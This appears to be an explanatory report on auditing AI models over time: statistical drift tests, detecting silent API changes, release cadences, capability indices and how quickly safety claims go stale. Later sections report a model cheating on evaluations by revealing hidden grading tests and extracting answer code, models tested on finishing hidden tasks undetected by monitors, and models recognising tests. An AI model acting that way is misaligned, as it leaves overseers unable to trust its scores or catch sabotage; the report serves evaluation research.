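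An auditor who tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changes. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of checks, which gives about 0.1% for 52 checks. She would then need more prompts, about 940 per check, to keep the same power.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. If a model refuses 95% of 430 requests on both dates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 3 percentage points either way. If 100 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

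### Comparing whole answers

A refusal test records only whether the model refused, which discards most of the information in each answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full texts. Its method can compare an API's answers on two dates, or answers from a company's copy of an open model with answers from the developer's published weights.

The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions where both have the same character. She then averages this similarity within each set and between the two sets. If the model is the same, a March answer should resemble a September answer as much as it resembles another March answer. The distance between the sets is the sum of the two within-set averages minus twice the average between them. If all three averages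 are 0.30, the distance is zero. If the average between the sets drops to 0.25 and the other two stay at 0.30, the distance is 0.10.

To check whether 0.10 is more than chance, she can run a permutation test. She pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the distance. After repeating this many times, she knows how often random grouping produces a distance as large as the real one. The threshold works as it does for refusals.

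Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They quantised some, storing the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarked others, making them favour certain words so that their text could be recognised later. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantisation. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

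In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. They used up to three sets of prompts, so they divided the 1% significance threshold by three to correct for multiple tests. Eleven services gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The size of the difference is only a rough guide to quality, because it correlated moderately with differences in accuracy on a programming test, and some services whose answers differed greatly from each other scored about the same.

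### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Checking a model every hour gets expensive if each check requires full answers. One project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since found ways to detect changes from the first token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues test whether a model has changed by using the token probabilities that some APIs return. They send the letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even when the model is unchanged, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. They therefore average each token's log probability over several requests in each period, average the differences between periods across tokens, and apply a permutation test. The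 choice of prompt hardly matters, because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights and so shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless input.

Most APIs don't return these probabilities. In the researchers' survey of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, only 23% of the working endpoints (each being one model as served by one company) did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called B3IT that needs only the output tokens. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and tiny numerical fluctuations decide which one the model gives. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two tokens.

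To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. At each later check, she samples it again and looks for a token that appears in only one of the two sets. With 50 baseline samples, the chance of missing a broken tie is negligible. False alarms are a bigger problem, because three later samples from an unbroken tie will all show the same token a quarter of the time, as with three coin tosses. Ten samples would reduce this to 0.2%. To keep costs down, the researchers take three samples from each of five border inputs and average the results.

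Both papers measure accuracy on small open models that the researchers altered by known amounts, some by a single step of fine-tuning. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

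| Method | What the API has to return | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Tokens | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | Tokens | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | Tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The B3IT figure comes from nine models and the others from five, so small differences between them mean little. In the B3IT comparison, model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Many of the alterations in this benchmark were tiny, and the method does better on larger changes than the table shows.

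A test with an AUC of 0.9 makes too many errors for hourly monitoring. With 8,760 tests a year, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 440 false alarms for each unchanged model. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, they therefore counted a change only if the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. One was in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which somewhat supports the company's assurance that its snapshots stay fixed. The researchers can't tell how many smaller changes their strict rule missed, because they have no independent record of what the companies did.

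The B3IT researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Most suspected changes never get this kind of confirmation. In the earlier study, researchers asked four companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details.

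### Choosing a test for a safety claim

The cheap methods detect that something has changed, but not what. New weights, a different system prompt and a new type of processor can all set off the same alarm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their method as a first check that prompts a closer investigation. For the auditor, this would mean monitoring Heron 2 continuously and repeating the refusal and jailbreak tests after an alarm.

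She can't wait for an alarm before repeating the safeguard tests, however, because the letter "x" contains nothing that a biology classifier would flag. When the developer loosened Heron 2's classifiers in May, the first-token probabilities would have stayed the same. Only dangerous requests, or harmless ones that resemble them, could have revealed the change. Safeguard tests therefore need their own schedule, with several hundred prompts each time.

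The cheap methods also don't suit some newer models. B3IT works best at temperature zero, which customers can't request in the latest version of Anthropic's API. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Its trial used inexpensive endpoints, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so its performance on the leading commercial models is largely unknown. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model. In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that a particular model produced each answer, but such proofs took minutes to generate even for a fairly small model.

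Most of these tests need stored answers from the first date, and a published score can't replace them. Evaluators can provide them by keeping the raw answers with the report, along with a few hundred ordinary answers from the same version.

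## Measuring how quickly models are replaced

The auditor can use drift tests to check that Heron 2 hasn't changed, but the results will matter less once the pharmacies move to Heron 3, so she wants to know how soon to expect a successor. Published figures for how often new models come out range from eight days to several months, largely because they measure four different things.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example from 2026 |
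|---|---|---|
| Interval within one model line | How soon will the model I use have a successor? | Claude Opus: 42 to 73 days |
| Interval between any releases by one developer | How often does this developer have something new to assess? | Anthropic: 25 days on average |
| Interval between releases across the industry | How often does someone who follows every developer face a new model? | About 8 days |
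| Time at the top of a capability index | How long does a statement about the most capable model stay true? | About 7 weeks (median since early 2024) |

The pharmacies use one model, so they need the interval between Heron releases. The industry-wide interval is useful to a government institute that tests every company's models, but it would make the pharmacies' situation look far more urgent than it is.

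### Intervals within one model line

The table below counts each new version in a model line once. It leaves out specialised variants and the unfinished interval since the latest release. The dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and most of the later ones come from Anthropic's *Release notes*.

| Line | Versions | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
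| Claude Opus | 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
| Claude Fable | 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 84, 69 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3, 3.5, 3.5 (October 2024), 3.7, 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 112, 124, 125, 87, 130, 141, 133, 90 | 124.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5, 5.5 | 357 | – |
| GPT | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 | 98, 28, 84, 49, 77 | 77 |
| Gemini Flash | 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 153, 63, 23 | 63 |

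The median interval between Opus releases was 73 days up to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and the two releases since then have lowered it to 70. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was online by September 3, at most 56 days after GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2 followed on November 17, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so that interval was at least 75 days. With both intervals included, the GPT median is between 75 and 77 days, whatever Astra's exact date.

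Release intervals differ more between model lines than between companies. Anthropic took almost a year to release a successor to Haiku 4.5, its small and cheap model, and released six new Opus models in that time. An evaluation may therefore stay current much longer for a company that builds on a small model than for one that always uses the flagship.

Anthropic kept serving Opus 4.1 for 254 days after its successor came out, and researchers can apply for access after that, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*.

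### How counting rules change the answer

The table omits GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, because it was a specialised programming model. Including it splits the 84-day interval into 56 and 28 days and lowers the median for GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 from 77 days to about 53. Leaving it out makes sense for a company that uses the general-purpose models, but less so for someone tracking what OpenAI's best model can do, because GPT-5.3 Codex took first place on Epoch's capability index.

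Release intervals also depend on which release date is used. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) dates Argon to September 30, Carbon to November 10, Hydrogen to November 12 and Neon to November 18. But only selected partners got Argon in September. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that the public got it on October 13. Counted from that date, Google released the four models in 36 days instead of 49. Limited releases are worth counting, since a model can do harm in the hands of a few hundred organisations, but they should be counted separately because mixing the two kinds of date makes intervals hard to compare.

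The four also did not each replace the one before. Neon sits between Hydrogen and Carbon in Google's range and scored only one point more than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, so a developer who had chosen Carbon eight days before Neon appeared had little reason to switch. But Neon did replace Argon in the Gemini app 36 days after Argon's public release, so a safety result for Argon lost its relevance to the app within about five weeks.

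### Releases by one developer

Anthropic launched public models on 12 dates between February 5 and November 9, 2026. The average gap between dates was 25 days and the median was 21, much shorter than the intervals within any of its four model lines. Someone checking every release would have had about three weeks for each.

The developer-wide interval also matters for claims about a company's most capable model. Fable 5.1 had no successor in its own line for 69 days, but Anthropic released Opus 5.5 21 days after it. In October, Epoch scored Opus 5.5 at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. By that measure, any conclusion that depended on Fable 5.1 being Anthropic's strongest public model needed rechecking after three weeks.

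### Why industry-wide gaps mislead

Suppose that seven developers each release a model every 60 days, at different times. Together they produce seven releases in 60 days, or one about every 9 days, although no customer sees a new model more than once in two months. In general, if the developers' average intervals are T₁, T₂ and so on, the average gap across the industry is:

gap = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …)

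Every developer added to the count shortens the gap between releases. With three developers, the gap would be 20 days. A study that covered three companies one year and seven the next would therefore show releases more than doubling in frequency, even if no company had sped up.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the best-known figures on release intervals. It counts 67 flagship releases by seven developers from March 2023 to mid-July 2026, treating models launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. If the trend continued, there would be a new flagship every day by about 2029.

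Segreto warns against taking the industry figure at face value, calling it "largely a composition effect". That effect explains why the gap is so short, but not why it has shrunk. By his averages, the industry-wide gap fell by a factor of 3.6 between 2024 and 2026. The gaps at the two leading companies fell by similar factors, 4 at Anthropic (from 116 days to 29) and 2.9 at OpenAI (from 103 to 35).

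### Whether each developer is speeding up

The composition effect also operates within a company. Anthropic now releases models far more often than it did in 2024, but Sonnet's eight intervals since February 2024 show no clear trend, ranging from 87 to 141 days. Opus's intervals shortened by about a third, from an average of 93 days for the two that ended in 2025 to 60 days for the five that ended in 2026. The company-wide gap fell by more than half, from 55 days to 25. Much of the difference between these declines comes from Anthropic running more model lines at once, especially since it added Fable in June 2026.

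OpenAI has released its main models at nearly the same pace since GPT-5. The three intervals from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 averaged 70 days, and the four from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 averaged 64. Adding GPT-5.3 Codex to the first period and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, to the second gives averages of 53 and 51 days. The large increase in pace came earlier, when OpenAI stopped saving improvements for occasional flagship models.

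Google's release pace shows how quickly a trend can reverse. In July, Segreto found that the average gap between Google's releases had widened in 2026. But from July 21 to November 18, Google released three Flash models and the four Gemini 4 models, an average of one every 20 days.

The other developers don't follow a common pattern:

- DeepSeek released a model every 63 days on average between January and December 2025, by Epoch's dates. It then took 144 days to release V4-Pro and another 98 to release its next model.
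- Moonshot averaged 62 days between July 2025 and July 2026. Its last two intervals, of 53 and 34 days, were the shortest.
- Meta released nothing in Epoch's list for a year after Llama 4 in April 2025, then three versions of Muse Spark between April and August 2026. Segreto's article overlooks the first two of these and says that Meta had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4.

The claim of acceleration holds for the number of releases, especially at Anthropic and, since the summer, at Google, but much less well for the time between versions of the same model. Daily releases would require either dozens of parallel model lines or updates so small that few customers would treat them as new models. Segreto is also sceptical, pointing out that companies can switch from annual flagships to frequent small updates only once. He says that another halving of release intervals would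 need a new cause, such as faster training or AI that automates research.

For planning evaluations, the shortest interval between releases can matter more than the average. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after 28 days, and Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after 42. The median interval for Opus is ten weeks, but in three of the seven intervals, the next model came out before a ten-week evaluation could have finished, even one started on release day.

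### Time at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Whether a model is "the most capable" depends on competitors' models as well as the developer's own. Epoch tracks changes in capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI measured the time from each leading model's release to the release of the next model with a higher score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch counts 17 leaders from then until June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

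Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's lead after 61 days with a score only 0.3 points higher. If a new leader had to score at least one point more than the old one, GPT-5's lead would have lasted 103 days. Under this stricter rule, the median completed lead after GPT-4, calculated from Epoch's September 2026 scores, rises only from 48 days to about 53.

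Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and this can change which model ranked first. In the data behind its study of leads, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so it never took first place. In the September data, Fable 5 did take first place, with 162.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, although neither model had changed.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times, but it often passed from one OpenAI model to another. According to the September scores, OpenAI held first place for 216 days in 2025 with four successive models, then for another 180 days with four more, until Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro on June 9, 2026.

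Recent leads have been longer than the median. Fable 5 led for about 12 weeks, until the start of September, though Anthropic suspended customer access for 19 of those days. GPT-6 Astra then held first place for at least 67 days, sharing it with Opus 5.5 from late September. Fable 5.2 passed both on November 9. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names its two subjects as the models now at the top of the ECI.

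The length of a lead also depends on the index. Astra and Opus 5.5 tied on the ECI in October, but Artificial Analysis scores Opus 5.5 two points higher. On that scale, Astra would have lost any lead over Anthropic's models by September 22, seven weeks earlier than on the ECI. A safety claim about "the most capable model" should therefore specify the index and the date. It should also specify the relevant capability, because a general index can hide large differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads overall and in mathematics but scores 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1.

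### How much capability each release adds

Segreto argues that release frequency means little unless each release still brings a comparable improvement. He prefers to measure improvement by the length of task a model can finish on its own, but the ECI can be compared directly with release dates.

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. The date of the change depends on the method. Its earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, compared the two years on either side of April 2024 and found that progress accelerated by 90% at that point.

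If capability grows at a constant rate, releasing models twice as often halves the average gain per release. For a developer that keeps pace with the frontier, the average gain is the annual growth multiplied by the release interval in days and divided by 365. At 14 points a year, releases every 77 days would add about 3.0 points each, and releases every 25 days would add about 1.0.

The Decoder interprets the recent changes at the top as faster but smaller. This is true compared with late 2024, when o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than 6 points. Since then, the steps have averaged about 1.8 points. But the four steps before o1-mini averaged about 1.0 point, so the steps haven't shrunk continuously.

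Averages are a poor guide to any one release, as Epoch's September scores for two model lines show:

| New version | Days since the previous version | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 75 | +1.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 111 | +5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 73 | +5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | +1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42 | +1.8 |
| Opus 5 | 57 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | +3.2 |
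| GPT-5.5 | 49 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | +2.4 |

In the GPT line, the largest gain came after the shortest interval, and the release after the longest interval showed no gain. Across all eleven releases, the correlation between interval and change in score is effectively zero (0.03). Some of the variation is measurement error, since the 90% confidence interval for a single score is typically three to six points wide. Still, the auditor can't assume that Heron 3 will closely resemble Heron 2 just because it arrives soon afterwards. Version numbers are no better a guide, as the gain from Opus 4.6 was five times as large as the gain from Opus 4.7.

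### Whether the trend held in late 2026

Epoch fitted its trend to record-setting models up to Fable 5 in June 2026 and extended it to the end of the year. Progress fell slightly behind the trend over the summer. By August 13 the trend had reached 164.5, but no model in the data had passed Fable 5's 162.5.

The autumn models more than made up for this. The trend for early September was about 165, and Astra scored 166 at first and 169 by October. The trend for November 9 was about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174 that day, at the top of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the trend but caution that it is one data point.

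From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 11.5 points in 153 days, or about 27 points a year, which probably overstates the change. The period starts just before a slow summer and ends on an unusually high score. Epoch also revised its scores during that time, raising Astra's by three points and Fable 5.1's by two. In November it also introduced a new statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

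The evidence rules out a slowdown but leaves open whether growth has sped up. It also suggests that frequent releases have not made each step small. Opus 5.5 scored about 7 points more than Opus 5 after 60 days, and Fable 5.2 scored 8 points more than Fable 5.1 after 69 days. Growth of 14 points a year would have produced gains of only 2.3 and 2.6 points. An evaluator who had treated either model as a minor update because of its version number and the short interval would have missed some of the largest increases in either line.

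## Which results go out of date, and how fast

Research that takes a year to reach print usually describes models that already have successors. To measure the delay, Iacono recorded the age of the newest model tested in each of 40 studies published between July 18, 2025 and July 17, 2026. The median age was 281 days. In the most current study the newest model was only 11 days old, and in the least current it was 939 days old. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters narrows the spread to 75–478 days.

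The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Quick publication does not guarantee a recent model, however, as the newest models in three preprints posted on July 15, 2026 were 455 to 722 days old.

Thirty-five of the 40 studies included at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only three clearly reran some of their tests on a successor, and a fourth added a late check with a newer model.

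Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, so these counts don't measure how common the problem is in research generally. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a much larger sample in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a database of academic papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these, they compared the tested models with the most capable public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the ECI, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. At the recent rate, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress, not counting publication delays.

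That figure may be too high. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full give the date of testing, so the researchers had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap or papers with stated dates tend to cover newer models. Part of the gap also arises because some researchers choose to test a cheap model when a stronger one from the same family is available.

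### A model's age and a claim's currency

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and products have changed. A 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead readers if the conclusion is about "AI" and the product sent some requests to another model.

In Iacono's classification, rankings and claims about what AI can or can't do are the most sensitive to new releases. Claims about a product's behaviour can go out of date whenever the product changes. Patterns of error may persist even when scores change, and findings about people and institutions often last longest. Iacono offers the classification as a reporting aid and has not validated it. Applying it to safety claims gives roughly the following order, with estimated durations.

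| Safety claim | What can end it | Likely shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop most attacks | A new jailbreak or a change to the classifiers | Days to months |
| The developer's best model is below a danger level | The next release | Weeks to months |
| The product misbehaves at a certain rate | A new system prompt, default setting or set of weights | Weeks to months |
| This pinned version is below a danger level | Better elicitation | Months or longer |
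| The model makes a characteristic kind of mistake | Training that removes the weakness | Often several versions |
| Relying on the model changes how people make decisions | A change in the product or in people's habits | Often years |

A claim about the best model can go out of date while reviewers are still checking the evidence for it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April.

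Findings about a model's characteristic mistakes can stay valid longer than its scores. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons found that it produced overoptimistic plans and revised them only when challenged. Anthropic had seen similar problems in earlier models. A warning to users about this weakness would have stayed accurate after an update that changed most of the scores.

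### Estimating shelf life from the safety margin

For claims about the best available model, a rough estimate of shelf life is:

shelf life = safety margin / rate of progress

The margin and the rate have to be measured on the same scale. Suppose a safety conclusion would fail for a model that scored 7 points higher on the ECI than the one tested. The highest score rises by about 14 points a year, so the conclusion should last about six months.

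Task length needs a different formula because it grows exponentially. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then finds the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. The margin is a ratio, and the formula is:

shelf life = doubling time × log₂(danger level / measured horizon)

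*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's fitted doubling time for the horizon as about 129 days for models since 2023. If the danger level is four times the measured horizon, the horizon has to double twice to reach it, which takes about 258 days. The doubling time for METR's whole record is about 188 days, so the same margin would last about 376 days. The faster rate is safer for planning, although these estimates include models only up to April 2026.

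The choice of tasks can also affect the result. *WeirdML time horizons* uses a different set of machine-learning tasks from METR's, and relies on language models to estimate how long each would take a person. These differences could change the number of hours reported for a model, but they probably affect the doubling time less. A danger level stated in hours therefore has to specify the set of tasks.

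Heron 2's margin is 20 percentage points on a laboratory test, so neither of these rates applies to it. Suppose Heron 1 scored 28% on the same test nine months earlier. The score then rose 12 points in nine months, or 16 points a year, and at that rate the margin would last 15 months. But two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress differs greatly between tests. The gains Iacono lists for GPT-5.6 over GPT-5.5, which came out 77 days earlier, include 5.8 points on a test of agents and 15.1 on a test of computer use. A 20-point margin would last about 265 days at the first rate and 102 at the second.

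These formulas don't apply to a pinned model, because it doesn't improve when its competitors do. They can help the auditor predict when a successor to Heron 2 might cross the danger level, but Heron 2's own margin shrinks only when someone finds a better way to use it.

The formulas can also miss unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, which the company does not plan to release. A rate calculated from public models is weak evidence of when a developer's internal models will cross a danger level.

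### Measurement error and sudden jumps

Both calculations assume that the measured score is exact. In September, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 158.7 to 164.4. If the true value is at the top of that range, 3.4 points of a 7-point margin are already used up, and the rest will last 94 days. Anthropic's version of the index, which uses internal benchmarks, is less precise. It puts Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and a true value at the upper limit would use up the whole margin.

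The error can be even larger for time horizons. METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours under its standard scoring, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. A fourfold margin above that estimate would put the danger level at about 45 hours. If the true horizon is 40 hours, the margin will last 23 days.

Progress can also jump. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that moved its whole capability trend upwards, after which progress continued at the old pace. This kind of jump removes part of the margin at once, even if the long-run rate stays the same. On the ECI, the adjusted formula is:

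shelf life = (margin − measurement error − jump) / rate of progress

The table applies it to a 7-point margin with a 3-point jump. For the time horizon, the table assumes a fourfold margin and a jump that doubles the horizon.

| Assumption | ECI margin lasts | Time-horizon margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, steady progress | 183 days | 258 days |
| True capability at the top of Sol's interval | 94 days | 23 days |
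| Exact score, sudden jump | 104 days | 129 days |
| Top of the interval and a sudden jump | 16 days | Already gone |

The events of 2026 provide a rough check on the simple method. Suppose that on July 9, when OpenAI released Sol, an analyst concluded that OpenAI's flagship would be safe as long as it scored below 168. Sol scored 7 points below that limit, so the method would have predicted that the conclusion would stay valid until early January 2027. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within eight weeks, and Astra's revised score of 169 is above the limit. The conclusion had expired by then, though nobody knew until Epoch revised the score.

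Some of that change came from the scale. Sol's score had also risen to 162 by the time Lee analyzed Astra, although the model had not changed. An analyst who sets the danger level as a fixed number therefore has to recalculate it whenever Epoch re-estimates the index.

Epoch's trend line would have given the analyst a better estimate, four months instead of six. It stood at 163.1 on July 9, two points above Sol, and was due to reach the danger level of 168 around November 12. Even four months was optimistic, because the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model already extended to 168.3 in July. A record-setting model released that month would have had about a one in twenty chance of passing the danger level.

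Experts have also underestimated the rate of AI progress. Early in 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the past trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found software forecasts made only a month earlier "much too conservative".

### Better elicitation and disputed scoring

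A pinned model's weights stay the same, but people get better at using it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation mattered much more than model version. A customer who keeps an old version could therefore lose as much of the safety margin as one who upgrades.

Better elicitation also makes old scores unsuitable for comparison. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete hidden tasks without a monitor catching it, it also ran an equivalent search for the most effective prompt for Mythos Preview. The older model then succeeded in 15% of cases against the monitor in use at its launch. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of cases without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its launch.

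Scoring rules can matter even more than prompts, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

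| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At 129 days per doubling, changing the scoring rule shifts the result as much as about 19 months of progress. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but someone worried about misuse or sabotage may care about what the model can achieve by breaking the rules.

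METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but Sol can't then also serve as evidence that the trend has held. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

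### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated". Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 45-hour danger level in the example above is well beyond that limit, so METR's current tasks could not reliably show when a model had reached it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

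Other tests have the same problem. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. A successor can't score higher, even if it is much better at this.

A safety test can lose its value well before models score 100%. A low score on a necessary skill is good evidence that a model can't do the dangerous task. Once models pass the warning level, the test no longer provides that evidence, and a high score doesn't prove that they can do the task. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a warning level of 0.80. Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

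In other areas, Anthropic has stopped using some saturated tests and discounted the results of others. It did not run its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. A version of the model without safeguards reached the higher danger range on a test of online influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated people.

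Harder tests can restore a measurable margin. Anthropic built one called CoBench from problems its engineers had solved, and expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%. But a new test has no past scores, so testers have to run it on older models before they can estimate a rate of progress.

### New attacks and models that recognise tests

The margin formula doesn't work for safeguards, because a single jailbreak can spread to thousands of users in a day. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions showed that one popular jailbreak can multiply the number of dangerous requests that a model answers. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, a test that didn't include it becomes a poor guide to the risk.

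Requests can also bypass the safeguards entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview ran without its blocking biological classifiers on one access path for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A test of the classifiers could have been accurate throughout those two weeks, but it would not have covered requests that never reached them.

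When models learn to recognise behavioural tests, a clean result becomes weaker evidence about how they behave. METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, but found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse problems. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

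### Anthropic's revised alignment risk rating

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic changed a safety conclusion about models whose weights had stayed the same. The June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. Its summary said "low" by mistake, and Anthropic (2026) corrected it on June 25. The Opus 5 system card of July 24 again described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. The August Risk Report then raised the rating to low, and the September system card for Fable 5.1 kept that rating.

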